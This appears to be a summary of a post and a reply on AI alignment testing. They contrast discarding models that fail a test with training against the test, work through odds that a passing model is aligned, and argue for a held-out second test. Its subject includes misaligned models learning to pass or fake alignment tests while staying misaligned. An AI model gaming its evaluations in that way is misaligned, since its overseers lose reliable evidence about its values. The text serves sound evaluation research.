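The post's main point is that rejecting models that fail a test is very different from training a model to pass it. In its example, every misaligned model that fails is very similar to some misaligned model that passes, so adding the test to the training objective would probably change failing models just enough to pass while leaving them misaligned. Nearly every model would then pass, and the chance that a passing model is aligned would stay near 10%. The 50% chance under rejection follows from the example's assumptions, while the 10% under training is an informed guess about how training would behave.

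A test only filters models if the developer discards those that fail and starts again from an unrelated idea. An evolutionary search that mutates the failed models and keeps whatever passes is closer to training against the test, and it will soon find similar misaligned models that pass. The post acknowledges that ordinary validation also uses earlier scores to choose what to try next, but says this is much closer to random search than to gradient descent.

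*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply, argues that training on the test can sometimes be the better choice. With any training method,

odds of being aligned after a pass = (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models) × odds before the test.

Training on the test usually lowers the first factor because more misaligned models learn to pass, but it may raise the second. In the post's example, rejecting models that fail gives odds of 9 × 1/9 = 1, so 50% of passing models are aligned. If training on the test made the test useless for telling models apart but raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, 60% of passing models would be aligned. The reply suggests that this could happen if training encourages good behaviour early, before a model's values settle and before it is capable enough to fake the test. Neither the post nor the reply offers experiments,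 so how the two factors change in practice is an open question.

The reply also objects that separate attempts aren't independent. The same people think of the ideas, and all the ideas may share a mistaken assumption. Suppose it is equally likely that no idea on the list works and that 20% of them do. The average is still 10%. If the first model passes, it has a 50% chance of being aligned. If nine models fail and the tenth passes, the chance is only 21%, because the failures suggest that none of the ideas work. A developer who keeps trying until a model passes ends up with an aligned one about 35% of the time.

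The reply therefore recommends using a good test to find out which training ideas work in trial runs, as well as to filter finished models. This selects among training methods, and a method that produces many passing models may be truly better or may only be better at getting models past the test. The developer therefore needs a second test that was not used to choose the method.
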